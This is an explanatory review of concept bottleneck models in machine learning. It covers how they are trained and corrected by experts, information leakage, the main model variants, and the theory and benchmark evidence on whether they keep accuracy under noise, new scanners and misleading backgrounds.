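# Do concept bottleneck models keep their accuracy under distribution shift when the concept predictor fails?

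## What a concept bottleneck model is and how its inputs can shift

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts a label in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts, properties that people can name, such as "black wing" on a bird or "bone spur" in a knee X-ray. It then predicts the label from those concepts, such as the bird's species or the severity of the arthritis. Because the intermediate values represent named concepts, an expert who notices a wrong one can replace it and run the second step again. An ordinary neural network goes straight from pixels to label, and the numbers inside it have no agreed meaning.

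Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, before the name "concept bottleneck model" existed, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and showed that these models could come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks, and sometimes match it.

Most of their tests used images from the same collections as the training data. In practice, test images often differ from training images, for example when a camera adds noise, a hospital buys another scanner, or birds appear against new backgrounds. This difference is called distribution shift. A CBM predicts the label from its concept predictions, so errors in the concepts can lead to a wrong label. The model has no other information to use unless the designer has added another source or a person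 corrects the concepts.

### From photograph to species

A CBM composes two functions, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The concept predictor $g$ maps an input $x$ to a list of numbers $\hat{c}$, one for each of $k$ concepts. The label predictor $f$ maps that list to a label. Task accuracy is the share of labels the model gets right, and concept accuracy is the share of concept values it gets right.

In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, a photograph of a raven is an input of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or about 268,000 numbers. A large image-recognition network, $g$, turns these into 112 concept scores, including high scores for "black wing" and "black beak" and a low score for "red belly". The second part, $f$, is a single linear layer. For each of 200 species, it multiplies every concept score by a weight and adds up the results. The model predicts the species with the highest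 total.

Suppose that $g$ gets one concept wrong and predicts a medium-sized bird. Black wings, a black beak and medium size fit a crow, so $f$ may well return "crow". Changing only the size to "large" can change the answer to "raven". *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair of birds to illustrate how a change in one concept can change the label.

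### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example carries an input, a label and a set of recorded concept values. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

- Independent training fits $g$ to predict the recorded concepts from the image, and fits $f$ separately to predict the label from the recorded concepts. The two parts meet only at test time.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, in the same way, and then fits $f$ on the outputs of $g$, mistakes included.
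- Joint training fits both at once by minimising a weighted sum of two losses, $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x), c_j)$. The first term penalises wrong labels and the second wrong concepts.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count in training. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training.

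An independently trained $f$ learns from correct concepts but receives $g$'s predictions at test time, so its inputs shift slightly even when the data do not. A sequentially trained $f$ can learn to give less weight to a concept that $g$ often gets wrong. Joint training also lets $g$ adjust its concept predictions to help predict the label, which improves task accuracy but makes the predictions less faithful to the concepts' intended meanings.

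### How an expert corrects a concept

Concept correction, called an intervention in the literature, means replacing a predicted concept value with an expert's value at test time and then running $f$ again. When the bottleneck holds probabilities, the expert only has to enter 1 for a concept that is present and 0 for one that is absent.

The sequential and joint bird models of 2020 pass logits to $f$ instead. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ turns it back into a probability. Logits are unbounded, so no finite value means "certainly present". To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues set its logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th if it is absent. This gives $f$ a strong signal within the range of its training inputs, though they call the choice ad hoc. When they rebuilt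 the joint model to pass probabilities, corrections worked better, but the task error without corrections rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

Two details of their procedure recur in later work. First, related concepts change together. "Red wing" and "black wing" belong to one group, and a single answer about wing colour sets every concept in that group. The 112 bird concepts form 28 groups. Second, the "expert" is usually an oracle, a program that always returns the concept value recorded in the dataset. An oracle makes no mistakes about colour, so its results are an optimistic estimate of how a person would do.

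### The datasets and the results of 2020

Much of the evidence comes from three datasets. The first, CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers rather than birders labeled 312 attributes, and they often disagreed. For example, one chose "red" for a belly where another chose "rufous". Koh and colleagues resolved these disagreements by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow is given that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species share.

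The recorded concepts in CUB therefore describe the species, not the individual photograph. A network that recognised the species by any means and returned that species' stored concepts would get perfect concept accuracy, so high concept accuracy on CUB does not prove that a model detects wings and beaks.

AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) has the same structure, with 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts whose labels are the same for every image of a kind. Some of these concepts, such as "smelly" or "solitary", are hard to judge from any photograph. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) uses about 37,000 of the dataset's images.

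The third dataset comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of patients who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it. It contains 36,369 knee X-rays, and the label is a severity grade from 0 to 3. The ten concepts grade bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space at several places in the knee. Radiologists assigned the concept values to each X-ray individually, and radiologists use the same features to decide the grade. OAI is therefore closer than CUB to the situation CBMs are meant for.

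On unshifted CUB photographs, the standard network of 2020 had a task error of 0.175, compared with 0.199 for the joint CBM, 0.240 for the independent one and 0.243 for the sequential one. The bottleneck therefore raised task error by a little over two percentage points with joint training and by between six and seven otherwise. Concept error was about 0.03 in all three CBMs, or three to four wrong values among the 112 for each photograph. This error is low partly because only about a tenth of the values are "present", so a predictor that always returned "absent" would have an error near 0.1. On OAI, the bottleneck did not increase the error. The root mean square error was 0.418 grades for joint and sequential training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for the standard network.

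Correcting concepts helped, with one exception. On OAI, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others without correction and best when the oracle supplied all ten concepts, as expected, since its $f$ was fitted to true values. The exception was a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, which got slightly worse when the oracle corrected it. Its concept values had moved so far from the recorded concepts that its label predictor could not use the true ones. Correction can therefore fail on ordinary inputs, so when it fails under shift, the shift may not be the cause.

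### Incomplete concept sets, bypasses and leakage

A concept set is complete if, once the concepts $C$ are known, the image $X$ adds almost no information about the label $Y$, or $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$. CUB is complete by construction, because the majority vote gives each species its own profile. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real datasets are typically incomplete, since concept labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. For example, a model that must identify reptiles without the concept "scales" will struggle however well it predicts the other concepts.

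Researchers study incomplete concept sets by deleting concepts from a dataset. A common incomplete version of CUB keeps 7 of the 28 concept groups (22 concepts in total), including bill shape and tail pattern but not wing colour. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an independently trained CBM reached only 47.6% task accuracy on this version.

Designers responded by adding bypasses, which give the label predictor information about the input beyond the concept values. Koh and colleagues had already suggested a side channel from the image to the label, but they warned that it may also carry information about the concept an expert is correcting, so the correction would not fully control how that concept affects the prediction.

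Information can also get through without any such channel. Leakage is information in the bottleneck that the named concepts do not account for. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using just two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. The true concept values were then always "no", so a classifier that used them could only guess, with 50% accuracy. They trained the concept predictor without reference to the odd-or-even task, but the label predictor still reached 69% accuracy using the concept predictor's probabilities.

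The predicted probability that a digit is a four depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and that distance differs from one digit to another. A label predictor can use these differences even when every probability amounts to "no". *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, the information about the label $y$ that the graded values $\hat{c}$ add to the yes-or-no values $c$. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 may not fix this. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry more information about the data than one might expect.

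Researchers disagree about whether leakage is a defect. The usual view is that it makes explanations misleading and corrections unpredictable. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete concept set needs some leakage to be accurate, and that leakage need not stop corrections from working. The main evidence is a model with a large bypass, trained with an extra penalty for predicting the wrong label when all concepts are correct. On the 22-concept version of CUB, it reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with the 47.6% above, predicted the concepts about as well, and improved further when concepts were corrected. Without the penalty, the same kind of model gained nothing from correction. These experiments support the argument well for unshifted inputs but do not test shifted ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts as legitimate the worry that leaked information may itself go wrong under a shift,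 which the 2025 paper named leakage poisoning.

### The model families

A strict CBM gives its label predictor one value per concept and nothing else. The value may be a yes or no, a probability or a logit. All the 2020 models described above are strict, but the digit experiment shows that they may still leak.

A hybrid CBM adds extra numbers, typically 50 to 500, alongside the concept values, and training lets them encode any information that helps predict the label. When an expert overwrites the concept values, the extra numbers don't change.

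In a concept embedding model (CEM), each concept has two vectors, one for "present" ($\hat{c}^{+}$) and one for "absent" ($\hat{c}^{-}$), and the network computes both from each image. The label predictor receives a mixture, $\hat{p}\,\hat{c}^{+} + (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{c}^{-}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of the concept. If the model predicts 0.1 but an expert knows that the concept is present, the expert sets $\hat{p}$ to 1, and the mixture changes from one tenth "present" and nine tenths "absent" to the "present" vector alone. That vector still comes from the image, so it can carry other information about the image to the label predictor even after the correction. During training, the method also corrects concepts at random, with a probability of 0.25 in later experiments, to prepare the label predictor for corrections.

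*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) introduced IntCEM, an intervention-aware version that takes this preparation further. Its training simulates sequences of corrections, penalizes labels that are still wrong afterwards, and fits a policy for choosing which concept to correct next.

Probabilistic CBMs (ProbCBMs) represent a concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and the distribution's spread expresses how uncertain the prediction is. According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), this uncertainty rises on CUB and AwA2 when something obscures the relevant part of the image. Correcting a concept replaces its prediction with a vector that is the same for every image, so, unlike in a CEM, the corrected concept cannot carry image-specific information.

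Post-hoc CBMs start from an already trained network. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) find a direction in the network's internal features for each concept, for instance from images with and without stripes, and predict the label from an image's position along these directions. The examples can come from another dataset, or a text description can replace them. A residual version also gives the label predictor the network's own features. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the model keeps its original task performance but is less faithful to the bottleneck.

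Label-free CBMs, from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), do not need human concept labels. A language model generates concepts, and a filter removes those that are too long, too similar to a class name or to each other, or too rare in the images. A second model then labels which images show each concept by scoring how well the concept's text matches each image. The concept values treated as true are therefore this model's predictions, which may also be less accurate on shifted images. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a similar method for chest X-rays.

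In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested most of these families on unshifted images. The figures are task accuracies in per cent.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Strict CBM (joint) | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7 | 72.1 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| CEM | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
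| IntCEM | 73.3 | 72.6 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| ProbCBM | 68.2 | 60.6 | 85.3 | 67.1 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0 | 48.9 | 90.3 | 75.8 |
| Post-hoc CBM, residual | 71.8 | 70.7 | 90.6 | 89.6 |

The CUB accuracies are lower than those reported in 2020, partly because the image network is smaller, so only comparisons within the table mean much. The strict CBM loses 11 to 15 points when most concepts are missing. Hybrid CBMs, CEMs, IntCEMs and residual post-hoc CBMs lose little more than two points at worst, which is why bypasses became popular.

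### Two kinds of shift

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, classify shifts by how they affect the concepts in an image. A low-level shift, such as noise, blur or coarse pixels, leaves the concepts unchanged, so a striped wing is still striped under noise. A concept-level shift changes which concepts appear, or in which combinations, while the correct label stays the same. Their example is a bird whose background changes from water to land. Such a shift does the most damage when the training data contains a spurious correlation, which is a link between a cue and the label that holds in training but fails at test time. TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with misleading backgrounds, is an example.

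Elsewhere in machine learning, "concept shift" means that the relation between input and label has changed, as when a medical board revises its criteria and the same X-ray now deserves a different grade. The term does not refer to named concepts. Choi and colleagues use "concept-level shift" to mean something close to the opposite, in which the correct label stays the same. They also define "complete" more strictly than most, calling a concept set complete only if a single label predictor could serve both the training data and the shifted data.

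Their definition of a low-level shift requires the distribution of concept scores to stay the same, but with a real concept predictor it may change. Noise can lower the predictor's score for "striped wing" from 0.9 to 0.2 even though any birder could still see the stripes. The error is then in $g$, and an expert can correct it. Under a concept-level shift, $g$ may be right about every concept while $f$ still fails because the combination of concepts was not in the training data, so an expert who checks the concepts will find nothing to correct.

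## When a concept bottleneck should keep its accuracy in theory

A raven has black wings and a black beak wherever it sits, so a model that identifies it by those features should recognize it against any background. More generally, if concepts relate to the label in the same way everywhere, a label predictor that receives only concepts should be unaffected by changes elsewhere in the image. Koh and colleagues presented this as a hope, and they did not expect just any set of concepts to make a model more robust. According to Choi and colleagues, a central premise of CBMs is that they should be insensitive to unimportant changes.

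Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

- The concepts determine the label. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, make the closely related assumption that the concept set is complete, which they write as $Y \perp X \mid C$.
- The relation between concepts and label is the same in the shifted data as in the training data.
- The label predictor $f$ has learned that relation, including for combinations of concepts that occur only in the shifted data.
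- The concept predictor $g$ still reports the concepts correctly.

If all four premises hold, the predicted label is correct. Only the last one involves the image, which suggests a way to divide up the model's mistakes.

### Splitting the error in two

Let $c$ be the true concept values and $\hat{c} = g(x)$ the predicted ones, let $f$ return a single label, and take all probabilities over the shifted test data. Then

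$$P(f(\hat{c}) \neq y) \;\le\; P(f(c) \neq y) + P(f(\hat{c}) \neq f(c)).$$

To see why, take any image that the model mislabels. Either $f$ would also mislabel it given the true concepts, or $f$ would label it correctly, in which case the errors in $\hat{c}$ must have changed the answer. Every mistake is in at least one of these groups, so the error rate is at most the sum of their probabilities.

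The label-side error, $P(f(c) \neq y)$, comes from the concept set and the label predictor, and the concept-side error, $P(f(\hat{c}) \neq f(c))$, comes from the concept predictor. Suppose that $f$ mislabels 50 of 1,000 shifted photographs when it receives the true concepts, and that the predicted concepts change its answer on 200. The model's error is then at most 25%. It is at least 15%, because a changed answer can be right only on the 50 photographs that $f$ mislabels with the true concepts.

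The two sources of error can partly cancel. A label predictor trained on $g$'s outputs may have adapted to $g$'s usual errors, which makes true concepts unfamiliar inputs. For example, the arthritis model with a very small $\lambda$ got worse when an oracle corrected its concepts. For such a model, the label-side error can be larger than the model's actual error.

### What correction can remove

When an expert corrects every concept, $f$ receives $c$ in place of $\hat{c}$, and the concept-side error becomes $P(f(c) \neq f(c)) = 0$. Correcting concepts does not reduce the label-side error.

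In a strict bottleneck, this holds however distorted the image is. Noise does not change which birds are in the photographs or what they look like, so a fully corrected model should be as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that strict CBMs' accuracy on clean and noisy inputs converged as corrections accumulated. They attribute this to each correction writing a fixed value into the bottleneck, whatever the image. Full correction does not guarantee the same accuracy under a concept-level shift, because the shift changes the true concepts that reach $f$.

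With a bypass, the label predictor computes $f(c, r(x))$, where $r(x)$ is whatever else it receives from the image. If $\tilde{x}$ is a noisy version of $x$, full correction produces $f(c, r(\tilde{x}))$ instead of $f(c, r(x))$. The two may give different labels, and the expert has no concepts left to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the bottleneck vectors of a CEM for clean and noisy bird photographs, and the two groups stayed apart even with every concept corrected. The distortion therefore survives correction, but accuracy measurements are needed to determine how many labels it changes. They also propose a formal requirement, bounded intervenability, that a corrected model do at least as well as the best classifier that uses only the corrected concepts.

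Even a strict bottleneck can leak, as the experiment with fours and fives showed. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) demonstrates this on MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects. The models had to predict an object's shape from concepts that contain little information about shape. Two kinds of model that restrict what passes from the concept predictions to the label reached about 24% accuracy. An ordinary CBM reached 99.9%, so most of its accuracy came from information outside the named concepts.

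Correcting every concept in such a model removes the leaked information, because the corrected values no longer depend on the image. But $f$ had learned to use that information, so the label-side error may be high. Correcting only some concepts leaves a mixture of corrected and leaky values. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could even increase a CBM's error on datasets where the concepts are informative.

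They also object to setting a logit to its 5th or 95th percentile. By Bayes' rule, the values a logit $z$ takes when a concept is present follow $p(z \mid c) \propto p(c \mid z)\,p(z)$, which depends on how $z$ is distributed over the data, and a single percentile can represent those values poorly. Correction still leaves only the label-side error in these models, but $f(c)$ then means the label predictor's output on the substituted logits, so any error from a bad substitution counts as label-side error.

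### How concept errors add up

A concept error that looks small can mean several mistakes per image. On ordinary CUB photographs, the independent and sequential models of Koh and colleagues had a concept error of 0.034, or $112 \times 0.034 \approx 3.8$ wrong values per photograph. On TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds mislead, the error was 0.072, or about 8.1 wrong values. (Koh and colleagues trained separate models on each dataset, so this is not one model before and after a shift.)

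If concept errors were independent, the chance of getting all 112 concepts right would be $0.966^{112} \approx 2\%$ at the lower error rate (3.4%) and $0.928^{112} \approx 0.02\%$ at the higher one (7.2%). But the independent model labeled 76% of ordinary CUB photographs correctly. Its concept errors must therefore cluster in some photographs, or its label predictor must often be correct despite many of them, and probably both.

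The tolerance is easy to see in a linear label predictor. It prefers "raven" to "crow" as long as

$$\sum_j (w_{\text{raven},j} - w_{\text{crow},j})\,\hat{c}_j + b_{\text{raven}} - b_{\text{crow}} > 0,$$

where $w$ are the weights and $b$ the constant terms. A mistake about concept $j$ matters to this choice only as far as the two species have different weights for it. Eight mistakes about concepts that carry similar weights for every plausible species may change nothing, while one mistake about size may turn a raven into a crow. Doubling the concept error can therefore do much more or much less than double the concept-side error.

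Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Interpretable but Fragile?*. They took an image generator with 15 explicit bird concepts, perturbed its inputs or switched some concepts, and compared a post-hoc CBM's labels for the original and altered images. The number of changed concepts did not fully explain how often the label changed. The distance that the CBM's own concept scores moved tracked label changes more consistently, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the CBM's reliance on task-relevant concepts. Because the concepts in the image could really change, the experiment measures how sensitive the CBM is to concept changes, not how often its concept predictor is wrong.

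### A linear model with an exact answer

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case algebraically. The input $X$ consists of $d$ normally distributed numbers. The $k$ concepts are $C = XB$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the target is $Y = Cb$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_Y^2$. An independently trained bottleneck model fits one linear regression from input to concepts and another from concepts to target, while a standard model fits one directly from input to target.

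They compared the excess errors of the two models, meaning the amount by which each model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples $n$ grows,

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck model}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_C^2 + (k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}.$$

The standard model estimates $d$ coefficients from a target that contains both kinds of noise, so its excess error is roughly $d(\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2)/n$. In the bottleneck model, concept noise affects the estimates of $d$ coefficients but target noise affects only $k$, so its excess error is at most about $(d\sigma_C^2 + k\sigma_Y^2)/n$. The ratio of these two errors gives the bound.

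With $d = 1{,}000$ inputs, $k = 10$ concepts, target noise $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$ and low concept noise $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$, the ratio is at most $(0.1 + 0.01)/1.1 = 0.10$, so the bottleneck cuts the excess error by at least 90%. If the concept noise is instead $\sigma_C^2 = 10$, the bound rises to $(10 + 0.01)/11 = 0.91$, and the guaranteed reduction is only 9%.

This result assumes no shift, so it is weak evidence about robustness. Both excess errors also shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, so the ratio describes how efficiently the models learn from limited data. That fits what Koh and colleagues saw on the arthritis X-rays, where a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as the standard model trained on all of it.

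Suppose a new scanner changes the relation between input and concepts from $B$ to $B'$, while the relation between concepts and target stays the same. With ample training data, both models predict $XBb$, but the best prediction is now $XB'b$. Their excess errors are equal, so the bottleneck loses its advantage. An expert can still correct the bottleneck model, but not the standard model, by supplying the true concepts. The bottleneck model's prediction then becomes $Cb$, and the only remaining error is the target noise.

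Other theory for linear networks is also limited to new data from the same distribution as the training data. *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023) works out how a bottleneck changes the expected error of a three-layer linear network on such data. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2024) shows that the error is lower when only some of the middle layer's units have to match labeled concepts.

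### Three formal failure modes

Choi and colleagues, whose accuracy measurements and adaptation method come later, do treat shift directly. They compare the concept scores and the predicted labels on the training data ($S$) with those on the shifted data ($T$), and define three failures:

- The concept predictor is not robust. A low-level shift leaves the concepts in the images alone, but the scores change anyway, so $P_T(\hat{c}) \neq P_S(\hat{c})$. The result is concept-side error.
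- The label predictor is not robust. A concept-level shift changes the concept scores, as it should, but the distribution of predicted labels changes with them, so $P_T(f(\hat{c})) \neq P_S(f(\hat{c}))$. This is label-side error, and a better $f$ could remove it.
- The concept set is incomplete. No available label predictor $f$ satisfies $P_T(f(\hat{c})) = P_S(f(\hat{c}))$. This too is label-side error, but retraining $f$ on the same concepts cannot cure it.

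These definitions compare distributions rather than individual answers, so they do not quite capture accuracy. If noise made a model mislabel some ravens as crows and an equal number of crows as ravens, the distribution of its labels would stay the same but its accuracy would fall. Read literally, the definition of completeness also allows a label predictor that always answers "crow". Choi and colleagues clearly intend a predictor that is accurate on both datasets. With that requirement added, the three failures match the premises well.

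In TravelingBirds, Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background during training, such as sky for every robin, and shuffled the pairings for the test. A concept like "black wing" belongs to at least ten species, so it appears against at least ten kinds of background, which weakens the link between concept and background. Koh and colleagues give this as the reason a CBM should do better than a standard network under this shift. But the concept predictor can still fail by relying on the background, because in training the background identifies the species, and on CUB the species determines all 112 concept values. The argument could even reverse for another concept. If every bird with webbed feet appeared on water, the concept predictor might learn to predict webbed feet from the water.

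For the label predictor, the clearest example comes from *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025). The model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. In training, every odd sum has the odd digit first, so the rule "odd, then even" works as well as the correct rule. The test uses only pairs with the even digit first. A model trained with labels for every concept had an F1 score of 0.97 on familiar kinds of pair and 0.40 on the new kind. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

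Bortolotti and colleagues then gave the label predictor the true digits, as a perfect expert would. It scored 0.31 on the new pairs because it had learned the wrong rule, which correcting the concepts could not fix. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a model recovers both the right concepts and the right rule if the training data allow no such shortcut. Full concept labels alone do not ensure this, because $f$ can rely on either of two concepts that always occur together in training.

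An incomplete concept set can reduce accuracy just as much, even when every concept is predicted correctly. Suppose the set describes colour but not size, and nine in ten of the black birds in training are crows. The best label predictor answers "crow" for all of them and is wrong 10% of the time. At a site where nine in ten are ravens, the same answer is wrong 90% of the time. If the set had included size, the change in proportions would not have affected accuracy. The arthritis data also had incomplete concepts. Radiologists recorded most of them only for patients who had at some point reached grade 2, on the original scale of 0 to 4, in at least one knee. The dataset used zeros for everyone else, so the concepts could not distinguish grade 0 from grade 1, and Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

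The premise that the relation between concepts and label stays the same can also fail, for instance when a model trained on adult birds is tested on young ones with different plumage. Experiments that correct concepts on CUB largely miss this problem, because an oracle returns the species' typical plumage even for a bird that lacks it. This keeps the label-side error artificially low, so these experiments test the concept predictor and any bypass much more severely than they test the concept set.

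### Bounds for shifted data

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, derived what they present as the first generalization error bound for CBMs, although Hayashi and Sawada had already analysed the case without shift. It applies to two-class problems and to models with concept embeddings, the kind of bypass a CEM has. For a label predictor $h$, the error on shifted data satisfies

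$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S^{c}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(\mathcal{D}_S^{c}, \mathcal{D}_T) + \eta^{c} + R \cdot \mathbb{E}_S\big[\lVert \hat{c} - c \rVert_2\big].$$

Here $\epsilon_S^c(h)$ is the error on data from the training distribution when the model receives the true concepts. The divergence $d$ measures how far the embeddings of the shifted data are from those of the training data. It does this using the largest change the shift can cause in how often two label predictors disagree. The term $\eta^c$ is the lowest combined error that a single label predictor can achieve on both datasets, so it is large when no predictor does well on both. The last term is the size of the concept errors multiplied by a constant $R$.

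The expectation $\mathbb{E}_S$ in that last term is taken over the training distribution, so the term does not change if a noisy scanner ruins the concept predictions. The damage affects the bound only through the divergence, which also reflects harmless changes in the data and distortions of the bypass. The bound therefore gives a reason to make the two sets of embeddings more alike, which is how Xu and colleagues use it, but a developer cannot use it to identify which part of the model has failed. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a bound of the same family to concepts learned on one dataset and used on another.

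Chen and Zhao split the error after a correction into the error of the concept predictor and the error of the module that relates concepts to labels. Their analysis also covers partial correction, where an expert's answer about one concept should change the model's predictions for related concepts. But it assumes that the concepts determine the label, so it leaves out the failure that occurs when they don't, which better predictors and more correction cannot fix.

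## Bottlenecks on foundation models under noise, new hospitals and changed backgrounds

Many recent CBMs are built on a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad mixture of data. CLIP, a widely used one, learned from captioned images to give an image and a matching text similar features. The developer freezes this network and adds only a concept layer and a label predictor. Choi and colleagues measured how much accuracy such models keep when the test images change, and compared them with classifiers that use the same features without concepts.

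### Five classifiers on the same features

Let $\phi(x)$ be the frozen model's features for an image $x$, a list of 512 or 768 numbers. Each concept is a direction in this space, as in post-hoc CBMs generally. The directions form the rows of a matrix $V$, so the concept scores are $\hat{c} = V\phi(x)$. The label predictor then computes $W\hat{c} + b$.

Choi and colleagues found the directions in three ways. Their post-hoc CBM takes them from example images of general concepts, such as colours and textures. Their label-free CBM uses concepts that the language model GPT-3 listed for the classes. The third, a 2020 method by Yeh and colleagues, learns the directions that best predict the labels. These concepts have no names, so the model is a CBM only in a loose sense.

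The two classifiers without concepts are a zero-shot classifier and a linear probe. The zero-shot classifier picks the class whose description ("A photo of" plus the class name) best matches the image, so it needs no training images for the task. The linear probe is a single linear layer trained to predict the class from $\phi(x)$.

Since $WV\phi(x) + b$ is linear in $\phi(x)$, the bottleneck only restricts which linear rules are available, and a linear probe could represent any of these CBMs. Yet the learned-concept CBM beat the probe by 17 points on clean CIFAR-100 images, which suggests that the probe could have been fitted better. Small differences between the probe and the CBMs therefore deserve little weight.

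The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over classes, on data like the training data and then on the shifted data.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 91.2 → 66.7 | 62.7 → 51.9 | 82.6 → 61.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 77.7 → 84.6 |
| Linear probe | 93.3 → 84.1 | 66.7 → 55.3 | 97.4 → 54.1 | 97.3 → 80.4 | 92.1 → 93.7 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 92.6 → 82.6 | 66.0 → 51.5 | 97.8 → 32.0 | 97.9 → 84.5 | 89.1 → 89.7 |
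| Label-free CBM | 95.2 → 81.2 | 68.4 → 52.2 | 98.8 → 46.2 | 98.0 → 83.7 | 94.2 → 91.8 |
| Learned-concept CBM | 96.3 → 89.8 | 83.9 → 72.3 | 98.8 → 45.0 | 97.2 → 90.5 | 97.0 → 95.0 |

The losses range from none to 66 points, and most of that range comes from how the shifted test sets are built.

### Noise and blur

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of everyday things in 10 and 100 classes. The shifted versions apply 15 corruptions, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Researchers usually test at the strongest, but Choi and colleagues chose the second weakest because the foundation model performed too poorly at the strongest to guide the adaptation method they wanted to test. They also used a version of CLIP that had been made more robust to small perturbations. Their results therefore show performance under mild corruption with a fairly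 robust foundation model.

Even so, every classifier lost accuracy, and these results give no evidence that named concepts filter out noise. On CIFAR-10, the post-hoc CBM lost 10 points and the probe lost 9, a difference too small to matter. The label-free CBM lost 14. On CIFAR-100, both CBMs with named concepts again lost more than the probe. The learned-concept CBM lost less than the probe on CIFAR-10 and about as much on CIFAR-100.

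These figures don't show whether the concept scores went wrong, since Choi and colleagues measured only labels. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) compared the concepts active for a clean CIFAR-100 image with those active for its corrupted version. They divided the number of concepts active in both by the number active in either. If each version activates 20 concepts and they share 9, the overlap is $9/31 \approx 0.29$. For a label-free CBM, the overlap fell to about 0.3 under noise. Corruption is a low-level shift, so most of this change is error in the concept predictor. The measure may exaggerate the error a little, because a concept scoring just above the cut-off for "active" can drop out after a tiny change in its score.

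Their own model represents each concept as a cone in a curved space, with a wide cone for "animal" and a narrow one inside it for "dog". A concept is active when the image falls inside its cone. The overlap was 0.3 higher on average, and accuracy was higher under 13 of the 15 corruptions. Some of that advantage was already present on clean images, where the model's best accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 67.9% and 69.5% for label-free CBMs on foundation models trained on the same amount of data.

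Zhang and colleagues found what looks like the reverse. When they added noise to the internal code of their image generator or switched concepts in it, the post-hoc CBM's label changed more often than a standard classifier's, although its concept scores stayed fairly stable. They treat this stability as a strength of the CBM, which it is under noise. But the scores also moved little when up to ten concepts had been switched, and if the generated images did show those changes, a good concept predictor should have detected them.

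### Changed backgrounds

Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of CUB photos and pasted onto land or water scenes, and the model has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In Choi and colleagues' version, every training bird appears on its matching background and every test bird on the opposite one. A classifier that used only the background would score 100% in training and 0% in the test. Random guessing would score 50%, so the probe's 54.1% is close to chance, and all three CBMs scored below chance.

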